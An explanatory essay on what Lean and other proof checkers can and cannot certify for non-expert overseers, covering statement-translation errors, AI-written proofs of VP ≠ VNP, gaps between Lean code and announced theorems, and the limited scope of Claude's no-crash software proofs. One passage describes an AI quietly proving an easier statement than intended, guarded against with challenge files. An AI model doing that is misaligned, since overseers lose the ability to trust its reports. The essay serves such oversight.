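Bugs in the checker are rare, but they do occur. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions one that affected Lean's soundness, meaning its ability to reject false proofs. Lean's chief architect, Leo de Moura, notes in a talk, *Lean* (2026), that users can export proofs and check them with a separate program, so a false proof would have to get past both.

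A non-expert can easily look for hidden assumptions in a machine-checked proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that the main files in one release used only Lean's three standard axioms and never used "sorry", which tells Lean to skip a missing part of a proof. A non-expert could ask for the same report on any Lean proof. She would find it much harder to check the definitions and whether the formal statement matches the claim in ordinary words.

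### When 2 − 3 equals 0

Suppose a reactor's emergency tank holds 2 thousand litres of water, and cooling the reactor takes 3 thousand. An engineer wants to prove that the tank holds enough, and writes the formal statement

supply − demand ≥ 0.

This reads correctly. But if the engineer has declared both quantities as natural numbers, which can't be negative, Lean's subtraction gives 0 whenever the true answer would be below zero. Lean therefore evaluates 2 − 3 as 0, which makes the statement true, and accepts a one-line proof that would also work for an empty tank.

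Writing "demand ≤ supply" instead fixes the problem. The statement then becomes 3 ≤ 2, which is false, so Lean would reject any attempted proof. Using integers, where 2 − 3 = −1, would also work. A regulator who doesn't know how Lean subtracts has no reason to prefer either version to the original.

Some translation errors become apparent when someone tries to prove the statement. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that accidentally allows zero, although the theorem concerns only positive whole numbers. This version can't be proved because it is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The dangerous errors leave a statement true but make it easier to prove, as in the tank example, or change its subject. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) describes an AI system that is supposed to translate "there are infinitely many odd numbers" but writes "prime" instead of "odd". Lean gives no warning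 because both statements are true.

### The proofs of VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about how hard certain calculations are. OpenAI released another proof later that day. Both came with Lean versions.

The conjecture concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, works them out for a three-by-three grid containing the numbers 1 to 9 in order. There are six ways to pick three numbers with no two in the same row or column. Multiplying the numbers in each set gives six products, such as 1 × 5 × 9 = 45, which combine as follows:

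determinant = 45 + 84 + 96 − 105 − 72 − 48 = 0

permanent = 45 + 84 + 96 + 105 + 72 + 48 = 450

The only difference is that the permanent has no minus signs. Mathematicians know fast ways to calculate the determinant of a large grid by adding and multiplying. The new proofs show that the permanent has no such shortcut. For a grid with n rows, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications must grow at least as fast as

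2^(c(log n)^(4/3)),

where c is some positive constant. This eventually overtakes n², n³ and every other fixed power of n.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and its Lean version has about 73,000 lines. No mathematician had checked the proof when it came out, so confidence in it rested on Lean. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the Lean versions certify the proofs to a standard well beyond what journals normally demand. He is impatient with people who call a proof wrong because its Lean version differs slightly from the written paper.

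A layperson can't tell a slight difference from a serious one, though he is right that a slight difference doesn't make a proof wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in around 38 of 290 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and adds that OpenAI never said it did. For example, one paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the Lean code covers only a corollary. Someone who saw "checked in Lean" beside each title could easily assume that Lean had checked the main theorem.

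A similar gap appeared when both companies disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic puzzles. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), OpenAI's Lean proof covered a weaker theorem than the one OpenAI announced. Anthropic wrote in its paper that AI models had compared its Lean proof with the printed one. Lean can't make this comparison because it can't check the printed version.

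A non-expert therefore still needs an expert, but the expert has much less to read. The length of the definitions behind a theorem matters far more to an overseer than the length of its proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a proof that, according to Xena, ran to 13 million lines. The theorem's statement takes only a few lines, and software confirmed that they matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's expert-reviewed library. By contrast, the statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

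Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, says in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but that his belief is basically an appeal to authority. A layperson's belief certainly is. But trusting an expert to read one definition correctly is less risky than trusting the same expert to find every mistake in a 70-page proof.

She may also need help to understand what the theorem implies. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it doesn't mean P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, is nearly solved. She might think so because VP ≠ VNP is often described as an algebraic version of that problem. But the theorem covers only methods that add and multiply, and ordinary computers may be able to use more powerful ones. It also doesn't give a figure for any particular grid. If c were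 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, the bound would exceed n³ only for grids with more than 134 million rows.

### Software that provably doesn't crash

Proof checkers also work on software, because a program is a formal object. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). Anthropic did this work with the company Theorem.

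Fuzz tests feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into formal statements about every possible input below 64 megabytes, and the kernel of the proof checker Rocq checked the proofs. The number of possible inputs is more than 150 million digits long, so testing could never cover them all. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs are about 180 million lines long and that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs during the work.

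EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out what the proofs cover. They show that the programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, but only when

- the input enters through one of 239 specified entry points and is under 64 megabytes
- the program runs one task at a time on a RISC-V processor, a type that most laptops don't use
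- the Linux operating system behaves as the researchers' model assumes, with a fixed amount of memory.

The proofs don't show that the libraries give correct results. A picture-viewing program, for example, might never crash but still show a blank screen for every file. Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the proof covers the fixed version, which may not be the one a company has installed. A manager who hears only that 123 libraries are "formally verified" could easily think Anthropic proved much more than it did.

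Errors in parts that a proof doesn't cover can do damage. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of one supplier, describes a formally verified cryptographic library that gave wrong outputs because of a bug in an underlying component. It considers the supplier's distinction between the component and the library accurate but misleading, since users got wrong outputs either way. Bhargavan (2026), who makes verified libraries, writes in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that developers should say precisely what they have verified and what they assume. A buyer should probably ask for that information before asking about the proof.

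### Does the formal statement match the words?

AI systems now write many formal statements as well as proofs, and they often get the meaning wrong. In a pilot study of graduate-level mathematics, *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) found that 19% of one system's translations changed the meaning in some way. One of its examples is the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum, where a translation can easily omit the condition that the set must not be empty.

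Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, tested an automatic check that passes a translation if Lean can read it and two AI judges from different model families agree that it is faithful. The check matched the majority view of human reviewers in 91.5% of cases. It rarely passed a bad translation but rejected some good ones, which is the safer error for an overseer. Zhang and colleagues also found that when an AI agent was shown Lean's error messages, Lean could read many more of its translations, but nearly half of those extra translations failed the check on meaning.

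Other methods make the comparison easier to inspect. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) calls for linking each passage of the original to its counterpart in Lean and labeling passages that are too ambiguous to settle. The links could help readers spot omissions, because a condition with no counterpart would stand out. Researchers can also write the formal statement in what Lean users call a challenge file before anyone attempts a proof, so that an AI can't prove an easier statement without anyone noticing. But Rute (2025) warns that the challenge file may also be wrong.

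Translating statements into a formal language is also hard outside mathematics. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) draws on exercises in which students translated everyday rules into one such language, Alloy. In one set, they produced an average of 137 different wrong versions of each rule, and 312 for the rule "A professor cannot teach colleagues".

The paper's remedy, having a language model write test cases, looks promising for non-experts. A university administrator who can't read Alloy could say whether the rule should let one professor take another's evening class. A formal version that gives a different answer is wrong. In the reactor example, a regulator could ask what the statement implies for an empty tank. Test cases can expose errors but can't rule them out, and somebody has to think of the right ones.

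There is very little evidence on how well non-experts do any of this. *LeanSide* (2026) observed 23 students using a system that checks proofs written in ordinary language. None knew enough Lean to write even a simple proof, and none got every question right on the first attempt without the system's feedback. But they were working on material from their own course, so the study doesn't show whether a layperson could spot a misleading formal statement, which nobody appears to have tested.

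### Why can't Lean check a claim about a drug?

Most technical claims are about the world, and no set of axioms describes a patient's kidneys. Someone could still give Lean these two premises about cisplatin:

1. Nobody whose kidney function is below a certain level should have cisplatin.
2. This patient's kidney function is below that level.

Lean would confirm that the premises imply she shouldn't have the drug, but hardly anyone would dispute that step. Doctors might dispute the level, which comes from clinical trials and judgement, or the patient's result, which comes from a test that may be out of date. If the user enters both premises as axioms, Lean accepts them without evidence.

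New information can also overturn a good medical argument, whereas a correct proof stays correct. For example, a good argument against cisplatin may fail once a doctor learns that the alternatives are more dangerous for this patient. Lean can't detect that such a consideration is missing, because the conclusion still follows from the premises it was given.

Before anyone can prove a policy claim, such as that a reactor valve is "safe enough", someone must define the phrase, perhaps as fewer than one failure in a million uses. People's disagreement is often about what that number should be, which no proof can settle.

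Formal proof can still check part of such a claim. An engineer might prove that the valve will hold if the steel has at least a certain strength, the pressure stays below a certain limit and the equations describe the valve correctly. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make the same point about software, where a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. The regulator could then spend her time finding out who measured the steel, and how, instead of following the engineer's calculations.
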